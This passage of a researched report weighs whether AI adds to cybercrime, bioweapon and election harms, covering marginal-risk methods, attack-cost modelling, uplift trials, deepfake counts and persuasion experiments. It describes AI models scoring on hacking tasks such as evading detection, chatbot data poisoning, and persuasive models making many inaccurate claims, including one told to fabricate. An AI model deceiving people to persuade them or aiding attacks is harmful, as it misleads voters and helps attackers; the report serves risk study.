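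People who make this argument can point to some precedents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes. It suggests looking back at cases such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017, which both spread between computers by themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) imagines an attacker using AI to find unknown flaws in a major operating system and then releasing a worm that could compromise millions of devices. NotPetya and a similar attack, WannaCry, which the paper says caused billions of dollars in damage, were far smaller than a $3 trillion disaster would be.

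NotPetya's makers didn't need AI, so part of the risk already existed. If the yearly chance of a $3 trillion disaster was 0.8 per cent without AI and is 1 per cent with it, AI accounts for only $6 billion of the $30 billion expected cost. By that measure, the existing $20 billion of crude crime is the bigger problem.

Estimating the risk of a disaster from a run of years without one is like a surgeon estimating the risk of death from an operation that has not yet killed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n trials, its highest plausible probability per trial is about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

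The rule follows from asking how high the yearly chance p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty years without a disaster rule out only yearly chances above about 10 per cent. Eypasch and colleagues give the shortcut for more than 30 trials. With fewer, the result is slightly too high: for ten years it is 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26 per cent. Ruling out the 1 per cent chance in the example would take about 300 years without a disaster.

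Even this gives the record too much weight. The rule assumes independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, but AI models and defences change every few months. Ten years without a disaster while models were weak therefore provide very little evidence about the chance of one in a year with strong models.

### Whether this reasoning can justify any fear

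A sceptic can reply that the same arithmetic works for any imaginable disaster, and makes a stronger case the larger the imagined loss. Ten years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly chance of anything from zero to 26 per cent. At $3 trillion per disaster, the expected cost could be anywhere from nothing to nearly $780 billion a year.

The sceptic is right about this. The rule of three shows which probabilities the record excludes, but gives no reason to believe in any of the others. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means starting from all available information about how likely the event is. For an AI disaster, that would include test results, past attacks, and how often people with the motive to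 cause one have tried and failed.

Safety frameworks do exclude some fears. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if five conditions hold:

- It can identify a route by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- It can measure the capability with tests.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause that harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
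- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A vague worry that AI will end badly does not meet the first two criteria. The $20 billion lost to crude crime does not qualify either, because such crime is familiar and the losses fall short of the required scale. Large fraud losses are therefore not evidence that OpenAI chose the wrong things to test, because it designed this framework for a different problem.

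But the five conditions don't show how large the risk is, and a small difference in its size can change the answer. In the example, the disaster outranks crude crime only if its yearly chance is above 0.67 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, its expected cost is $15 billion. Ten years without a disaster would occur 95 per cent of the time if the yearly chance were 0.5 per cent and 90 per cent of the time if it were 1 per cent, so the record is little help in telling the two apart.

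Companies can make a wrong forecast less damaging by making precautions conditional on what a model can do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since changed, it could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place. The FAR.AI talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* presents such rules as an elegant way to use capability tests when people disagree so much about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in 20 years can accept the same rule. If the capability never arrives, the company has spent money on little besides tests. The rule does less to settle the dispute with sceptics, who mostly doubt that the capability would cause much harm once it existed.

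### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be no rise in harm over a period that its defenders had named in advance, even though strong, cheap models were widely available. The models would have to be past a stated threshold, such as OpenAI's High level. Attackers would also have to be able to use them without a company refusing their requests or closing their accounts, because otherwise the safeguards might explain the low harm. The period should be longer than the adoption lag. Given the 27 months on Dread, it should probably be at least three years.

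If three such years passed without a rise in harm, defenders of the view could hardly keep saying that attackers needed more time. They could still say that models had not reached the threshold that matters, but they would need to name the missing ability. The argument about rare disasters would barely change, since three years without a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above 63 per cent. Evidence against that argument would have to be more indirect, such as trials showing that people with the best models get stuck at the same step as people without them. A lack of medium-sized incidents would also count, because anything that makes a $3 trillion attack more likely should probably make $1 billion attacks more common too.

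The test has barely begun. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, with safeguards. Even if an equally capable model without safeguards had been available from that month, the three years would not be up until February 2029.

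## The view that a capability matters by what it adds

People who hold a third position judge AI by how much it adds to the best method an attacker already has, not by past harm or raw capability. A model that writes perfect phishing emails adds little if criminals can already buy templates that work as well, but a mediocre model could add a lot if it took over the most expensive part of a fraud. They can therefore agree with the sceptics about one crime and with the safety teams about another.

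*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that AI companies increasingly assess their models by how much risk they add. It calls the approach sensible in general, partly because added risk is easier to measure than total risk. Added risk is still hard to measure well, and the result depends on what the new model is compared with.

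### Six steps from a threat to its added risk

The best-known method has six steps and comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Kapoor and colleagues designed it for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A developer can't take such a model back or see how people use it. But the method would work for any AI system. The paper illustrates it with two kinds of misuse: finding flaws in software, and making fake sexual images of real people.

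1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The people looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. Those making sexual images are usually individuals or online groups, and their targets include people they know.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Hackers have long used automated tools to find flaws. People have long faked sexual images in Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram used older machine learning to make more than 100,000 of them.
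3. Describe the existing defences. Software companies run the same flaw-finding tools on their own products and pay outsiders who report problems. Social media platforms can remove sexual images, but the software for making them is already widespread.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models. For sexual images they found real incidents with clear harm, because people could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and then share it with others who had no technical skill.
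5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. AI can help them find and fix flaws too. Image generators, by contrast, can run on a phone, so nobody can recall them, although platforms can still act against models adapted for abuse.
6. State the assumptions. For software flaws, one assumption was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

They concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, the more technically impressive use, but considerable risk in making sexual images. The conclusion about software dates from February 2024, however, and models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's Astra, which found two unreported flaws during testing, is not an open model, so it doesn't directly contradict that conclusion, but it shows how quickly the assumptions in the sixth step can become outdated.

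Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The weakest step was usually the evidence of added risk:

| Misuse studied | Evidence of added risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Absent | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Malware | Absent | Comparison with web searches or closed models |
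| Disinformation | Absent | Demand for the content and the cost of spreading it |
| Biological weapons | Absent | Comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Fake sexual images of adults | Partial | Comparison with closed models and Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | Complete | Nothing |

The disinformation study, for instance, showed only that AI made propaganda cheaper to write. The study of child abuse images did better, partly because it first established that computer-generated images were rare.

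A study with a low score could still be right, but it could not show by itself that open models had made society less safe. Kapoor and colleagues also scored studies whether or not they had compared AI with older tools, so some of the gaps reflect what the researchers had set out to do. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

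Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the six steps have limits. The steps don't weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the benefits, and they cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. They also produce a judgement such as "low" or "considerable", not a number.

### Pricing an attack stage by stage

For hacking, one way to get a number is to measure costs. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI drastically cheapens stages of an attack that used to take a lot of money, time or skill. The team, from Google DeepMind, divided attacks into the seven stages of a standard industry model:

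- reconnaissance, or researching the target
- weaponization, or preparing the malicious software
- delivery to the victim
- exploitation of a flaw
- installation on the victim's system
- command and control, or communicating with the installed software
- actions on objectives, such as stealing data

To choose realistic attacks, the team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past breaches. They settled on seven common types, from phishing to "zero-day" attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

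To find the most expensive stages of an attack, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days of labour it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI, and the team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. On average, weaponization accounted for 36 per cent of the cost, reconnaissance for 19 per cent and actions on objectives for 18 per cent. Excluding one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, lowers the last figure to 11 per cent.

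These shares come from a few exceptionally damaging attacks, so they are a poor guide to ordinary crime, where a gang can rent its malware. Rodriguez and colleagues also define a bottleneck narrowly, as any stage that takes at least 10 per cent of the resources. A stage that takes less can still limit an attack, as recruiting money mules does because they are in short supply.

Finally, the team tested the skills those stages require by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished hacking challenges and up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection and 30 per cent on developing malware, but 11 per cent on gathering information and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. The team concluded that AI was mainly making attackers faster and more productive, and that existing tests paid too little attention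 to skills such as avoiding detection.

The scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. Its weak point is inferring an attacker's savings from a model's score. If a model solves 40 per cent of the challenges in a category, an attacker doesn't necessarily save 40 per cent of the cost, because a person may still have to notice the failures and do that work by hand.

An example with invented figures shows why the stages matter. Suppose an attack costs $100:

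| Stage | Cost without AI | Saving if AI halves the cost | Saving if AI makes it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the victim | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| Getting into the network | $15 | $7.50 | $15 |
| Writing malware | $15 | $7.50 | $15 |
| Working inside the network | $30 | $15 | $30 |
| Collecting the money | $20 | $10 | $20 |

The saving on the whole attack is the stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes. Halving the cost of malware saves 7.5 per cent, and halving the cost of work inside the network saves 15 per cent. A model that wrote malware for free would save at most 15 per cent, and less if the gang could already buy malware for under $15. A company that tested only malware writing could get an alarming score for a capability that hardly changed the cost of the attack.

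The same before-and-after comparison can cover risk as well as cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from several kinds of attack without AI, estimates it again assuming that every attacker makes full use of AI, and takes the difference.

### Trials with and without AI

Expert estimates can be badly wrong, so some researchers measure the effect of AI directly. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI and compare the results. Some of the most detailed trials are in biology, where companies and governments worry that AI could help a novice make a weapon.

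*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, which took place in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of those 77 (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

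The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further through the procedures, although both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

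The effect was much larger for biology problems that people could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. One likely reason is that AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching someone to handle cells. If so, AI helps a great deal with knowledge, which was not the main obstacle in the laboratory.

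Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. A trial that always puts a person in charge can therefore understate what AI adds when it can work alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 competitors who used an AI assistant and ran AI agents on the same challenges. This comparison helps show how much human involvement still improves results, but measuring how much the assistant helped the competitors would also require a group without it.

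Trials have practical problems too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI, and that companies may update a model partway through. Both happened on a small scale in the virus trial, where four people in the control group admitted occasional AI use and the AI group gained access to two new models.

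A larger problem with applying such trials to crime is that the volunteers are not criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that a truly representative group of participants would probably be impossible to recruit, and that AI may help a group differently from an individual. A trial might overstate what AI adds for a fraudster who can already rent tools and hire specialists, because the control group has only a search engine. It might also miss gains in scale, which may be the main benefit. If AI lets a fraudster hold 1,000 scam conversations at once without being more convincing in any of them, a trial that tests one conversation at a time would find no effect.

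### Which baseline to use

Choosing a comparison gets harder as AI becomes part of ordinary crime. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which covers what people could do without modern AI (for instance, with the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that AI developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

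The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each new model makes the $100 attack 5 per cent cheaper than it was with the previous model. After ten models, the attack costs about $60. Against a post-AI baseline, which includes earlier models, each model cuts the cost by only 5 per cent, although together they cut it by 40 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns developers of open models against comparing each release only with earlier ones.

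Some companies go further and compare their models with their rivals'. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks did this. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they might relax their own safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, since attackers could use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this reasoning holds for misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They also compare the policy to an airline asking a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people, and find it hard to imagine the regulator agreeing.

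The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole idea as an excuse. It argues that a developer can keep every increase acceptable by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent a month together add 10 per cent. A commenter gave a clearer example, although it concerns AI that could kill everyone, not crime. If each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building such a system, and a 10 per cent chance of making it safe, the chance of disaster is about 89 per cent. With two developers it is about 86 per cent, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk that is already very high.

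That small figure is a correct estimate of what the third developer added, but it is a bad reason to let all three continue. The objection is strong when marginal risk is used to decide what is acceptable, and much weaker when it is used to find out what AI changes. A post-AI baseline suits a company deciding whether withholding one model would make any difference, but researchers need a pre-AI baseline to judge whether AI as a whole has made crime worse. OpenAI's condition that older tools, such as those from 2021, could not cause the same harm is close to a pre-AI baseline.

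An assessment also needs to state the increase in absolute terms, whichever baseline it uses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. Some dangers have no ordinary version to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

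### When small savings combine

Measuring each stage of an attack separately can also hide a large change in the whole. If an AI system made every stage of the $100 attack 20 per cent cheaper, the attacker would save $20, which is more than they would save if the malware were free. A tester looking for one dramatic improvement would miss this saving because it is spread across the stages.

A small saving in the cost of an attack can lead to a large rise in crime. A gang that expects to gain $90 from a victim would lose money if the attack cost $100, but would profit if it cost $85. If many potential victims would yield between $85 and $100, this 15 per cent saving could greatly increase the number of attacks.

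AI agents pose a more basic problem for the method, because most of the stage costs measure human labour. If an agent could do everything up to collecting the money for $5 of computing, the attack would cost $25 instead of $100, and a gang with $1,000 could carry out 40 attacks instead of ten. Anyone testing single stages would have predicted a saving of $30 at most. Even if the agent got in on only one attempt in four, each successful attack would cost $40. The best test of such figures is the cost per breach in the attacks that agents ran in 2026.

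Collecting the money would now account for $20 of the $25 cost, so an even better hacking model could save the gang at most another $5. For a spy with no money to collect, the agent would cut the cost of the attack from $80 to $5.

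## Elections: which deceptions spread and which persuaded

Elections are a useful test of these views because the warnings about them were tied to specific dates. After the 2020 US election passed with few deepfakes, people worried instead about 2024, when dozens of countries would vote and almost anyone could clone a voice or generate a photograph. The evidence since then shows much more clearly which deceptions spread than which ones persuaded anyone.

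### The warnings for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false and manipulated information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It attributed much of the concern to the chance that people would use AI to flood the world with false stories. Almost three billion people were due to vote, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico, the UK and the US. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about fake AI content. Hany Farid, who had analysed the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, feared a "bombshell" image or recording around election day, according to Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*.

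Different evidence would confirm each of these fears. A single fake at the right moment would have confirmed Farid's fear. The Davos ranking covered false information of every kind, so a year of ordinary political lying could confirm it even if AI played almost no part.

### What the counts found

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine logged in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 were deceptive, but could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Four of those were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political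 deceptions.

WIRED's list depended on what reporters noticed and recognised as AI, and they got at least one case wrong, a video that used a hired actor. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, started in September 2023, had 133 entries. Both totals are very small for a year with so many elections. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the low counts could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that many went unrecorded.

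The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only confirmed AI falsehoods that went viral, finding 16 during the UK's 2024 general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In January 2025 the institute's Sam Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence of AI falsehoods meaningfully affecting any result in 2024. He gave two reasons: there were few AI items compared with, for instance, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them often already agreed with the message. His team worked from openly available material, so it could easily have missed fakes that circulated only in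 private chat groups.

The institute found far more viral AI falsehoods in the US presidential election than in the earlier elections, though the number was still moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

Both lists left out falsehoods made without AI, so they can't show how AI compares with other methods. *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, from the US education charity the News Literacy Project, allows that comparison for the US presidential race. The project collected 941 false claims of all kinds, and only 6 per cent involved AI. In 147 cases, nearly three times as many, people asserted something false without offering any evidence. Shortly before election day, the News Literacy Project's *Experts* reported that about 44 per cent of the examples took real material out of context, such as old footage with a new caption.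 That is roughly seven of these "cheap fakes" for every AI item. Kapoor and Narayanan cite even wider gaps elsewhere. A fact-checker in India reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

The project's staff surely missed some AI items, but probably not enough to reverse the ranking. AI would match material taken out of context only if they had missed about six AI items for every one they found.

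Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported the lowest figure. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) put AI content at less than 1 per cent of fact-checked misinformation during major elections that year. Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs, and the company had an obvious interest in a low figure. He gave no totals, and his wording suggests that he compared AI content on elections, politics and social topics with fact-checked falsehoods on every subject, which would make AI's share look smaller than it was among political falsehoods. The figure also covers only Meta's platforms. Meta's own investigators noticed that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead.

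All of these are counts of items, so a clip with ten views counts as much as one with 10 million. Fact-checkers also detect AI images and voices far more easily than AI text, and they would normally record a false post drafted with a chatbot as an ordinary lie. Zeve Sanderson, who studies digital information at New York University, told Michigan Public that researchers still lacked a rigorous sense of who had used generative AI at scale, and for what. The sceptics' claim about totals therefore holds up well for pictures, audio and video in 2024, but little is known about text.

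### The fakes that should have worked

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Democratic consultant who hired him later said he had wanted to raise the alarm about AI. According to *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the call made little apparent difference to the vote.

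Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that the trick works only on people who believe the president is phoning them personally. So AI saved the consultant perhaps a few hundred dollars. The 20 minutes may matter more than the money, because on the eve of an election, an attacker who can respond to the day's news within the hour has an advantage over one who must first find an impersonator.

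The Slovak case comes closer to what Chesney and Citron feared in 2019. Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording went viral. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party then came second. The recording is probably the best candidate for a deepfake that changed a national result, but almost the only evidence is that the defeat came after the recording spread. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare voters who heard it with similar voters who didn't. Schneier on Security says it is unclear whether this fake, or the many like it in 2024, had any real effect.

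Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, an operation based in China spread deepfake videos, including a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called the operation the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) notes that people quickly uncovered both this deception and the Biden call.

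### The stories that spread without AI

The most famous falsehood of the 2024 US campaign was the claim by Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The claim spread widely without forged evidence, and AI pictures of threatened animals appeared online in large numbers only afterwards. Rumours about the federal government's relief work after Hurricanes Helene and Milton spread in a similar way. Bruce Schneier, the security writer, told Tuquero that AI did not drive the spread of either the pet story or the hurricane rumours.

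Foreign governments often did without AI too. In one video, an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Analysts traced the video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. Another Russian-linked operation, CopyCop, did use AI during the UK campaign. It had chatbots rewrite real news stories to suit Russia's aims. According to Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024), the operators left some of their chatbot instructions in the published articles, which attracted little attention. Some did reach tens of thousands of people after Russian media influencers shared them.

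The most successful American deepfakes also fit the argument that distribution is the bottleneck. A parody advert in which a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" reached its peak only after Elon Musk, who owned X and had publicly backed Trump, reposted it in July 2024. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. Critics helped spread a deepfake of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Gilbert + Tobin report that its ten most influential sharers included three news organisations and a fact-checker, which were warning people that it was fake.

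There are early signs that AI could also do some of the distribution. In one campaign on X, the operators used AI software to create many fake profiles that could post automatically and then like, repost and comment on each other's posts. It is less clear whether real people paid attention. During the UK election, most bot activity was still the older practice of spamming comment sections to make an opinion look popular.

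Low-tech falsehoods should be held to the same standard of evidence as AI deceptions, and nobody has shown that the Springfield story changed votes either. Tuquero writes that Trump's repeated false claims about non-citizens voting "paid off", because more than half of Americans said in October 2024 that they were concerned about it. The poll doesn't show how many would have been concerned without his claims. The low-tech falsehoods clearly spread further than the AI deceptions, but the evidence that they persuaded more people is weak.

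Some of the more plausible cases of AI winning votes involved no deception, so a count of deceptive deepfakes leaves them out. Jason Palmer, an obscure Democrat, beat Biden in the American Samoa primary, partly thanks to AI-written emails and texts, although fewer than 100 people voted. In Tokyo, an unknown independent, Takahiro Anno, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions from voters and came fifth out of 56 candidates for governor. In Indonesia, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with cute AI cartoons, and he won the presidency. The cartoons were obviously artificial, and drawing them by hand would also have been cheap.

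### Harms that an election result doesn't show

During the 2024 UK campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom described feeling distressed and sick. Stockwell warns that women may become less willing to stand for office if this continues. Fakes that didn't change votes also led to spikes in online abuse against the people they depicted. AI was central to these harms, as it was to the harm done to Rana Ayyub in 2018, but vote counts would not reflect them.

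The elections also produced examples of what Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally and a montage of his own gaffes were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked edited, so people claimed he did not exist, and he received abuse. This method is low-tech, because none of these people had to make a deepfake, but only AI could have made it plausible. Loud warnings about deepfakes can therefore help liars. News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* describes a growing belief that nobody can tell what is real, and social media accounts that exploit this belief by dismissing genuine photographs.

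It is unclear how much a politician gains by dismissing a true story as AI-generated. Politicians denied true stories before AI existed, so blaming AI should be compared with an ordinary denial. When reporters can check the denial against thousands of witnesses, as with the Harris rally, it may persuade only people who wanted to believe it.

### Whether wider use means more harm

AI misuse in elections broadened during 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) identifies scams, attempts to keep voters at home, and more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk. It also describes data poisoning, in which someone plants false material so that a chatbot will repeat it.

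Evidence from ordinary advertising gives reason to doubt that AI-made ads would change many votes, even if they were used more widely. Besides the field experiments that found an average effect of zero, Simon and Altay cite a study that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. It found no detectable change in turnout, views of the candidates or polarisation. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. To do serious harm by persuasion, AI-made ads would have to work much better than the ads they replace.

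Surveys can't settle whether deepfakes changed votes, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Gilbert + Tobin reports that in one poll before the 2024 US election, 48 per cent of Americans felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but they may have been thinking of a fake that confirmed what they already thought. A trader in Jaipur told NPR that he enjoyed AI memes portraying the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as a stupid thief, but that he had already decided how to vote. Farid thought the 2024 fakes had affected people's thinking but hadn't changed the outcome of the US election. A proper test would show one group of voters an advert with AI material and a similar group the same advert without it, then compare their views some weeks later.

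### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Researchers have run many such tests on AI conversation, which is harder for a campaign to produce by older means than a picture or a leaflet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in average final rating between the people the AI tried to persuade and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

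On average, the AI moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on the scale. This figure measures the size of the shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, but less strongly. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change.

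Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This is the best argument that AI adds something to political persuasion, because no campaign could pay people to talk for nine minutes, the average length here, with every voter it wants to reach. Chatbots offer a similar saving in Herley's model of scam emails, where they make it affordable to answer everyone who replies.

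Several other results contradict common assumptions about which AI systems to fear:

- Tailoring arguments to the individual, the danger that many early forecasts stressed, added only about 0.4 points on average.
- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart.
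- A small open model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9 once the researchers used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. That put it level with GPT-4o.

A safety team that watches only the largest models could miss a persuasive smaller one, and a propagandist could use one to avoid a large company's restrictions.

The AI persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive set-up, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, against 16 per cent on average. To test whether the falsehoods themselves were persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up. It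 made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In these experiments, deception seems to have been a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

People's views on a policy are easier to change than their loyalty to a candidate, particularly in a polarised country. Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates before elections. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. The smaller American effect fits Kapoor and Narayanan's suggestion that voters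 in close, polarised races already get about as much persuasion as they can absorb.

People who report a changed opinion on a scale also don't necessarily act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get participants to sign real British petitions. The chatbots did not reveal this aim, and the control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling. The persuasion did carry over into behaviour, but signing an online petition while already taking part in a study takes much less effort than going out to vote or voting against one's usual party.

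### Getting anyone to listen

Political scientists divide persuasion into two stages, receiving a message and accepting it. A voter has to encounter the message and pay attention to it before it can convince them. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to read, watch or chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether voters would receive the message on their own. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages.

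Two experiments, with about 10,400 Americans in total, tested the accepting stage. In the first, one group watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while another discussed the subject with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. The second experiment compared a newer Claude with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again did no better than the human message. A marginal-risk assessment calls for this kind of comparison with existing methods, and the results suggest that AI adds little once people are listening.

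For the receiving stage, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting real people to talk to the chatbot. The second round's advert offered each person $1 and reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (about one in 113) made at least two statements to the chatbot.

They then worked out what it costs to persuade one person:

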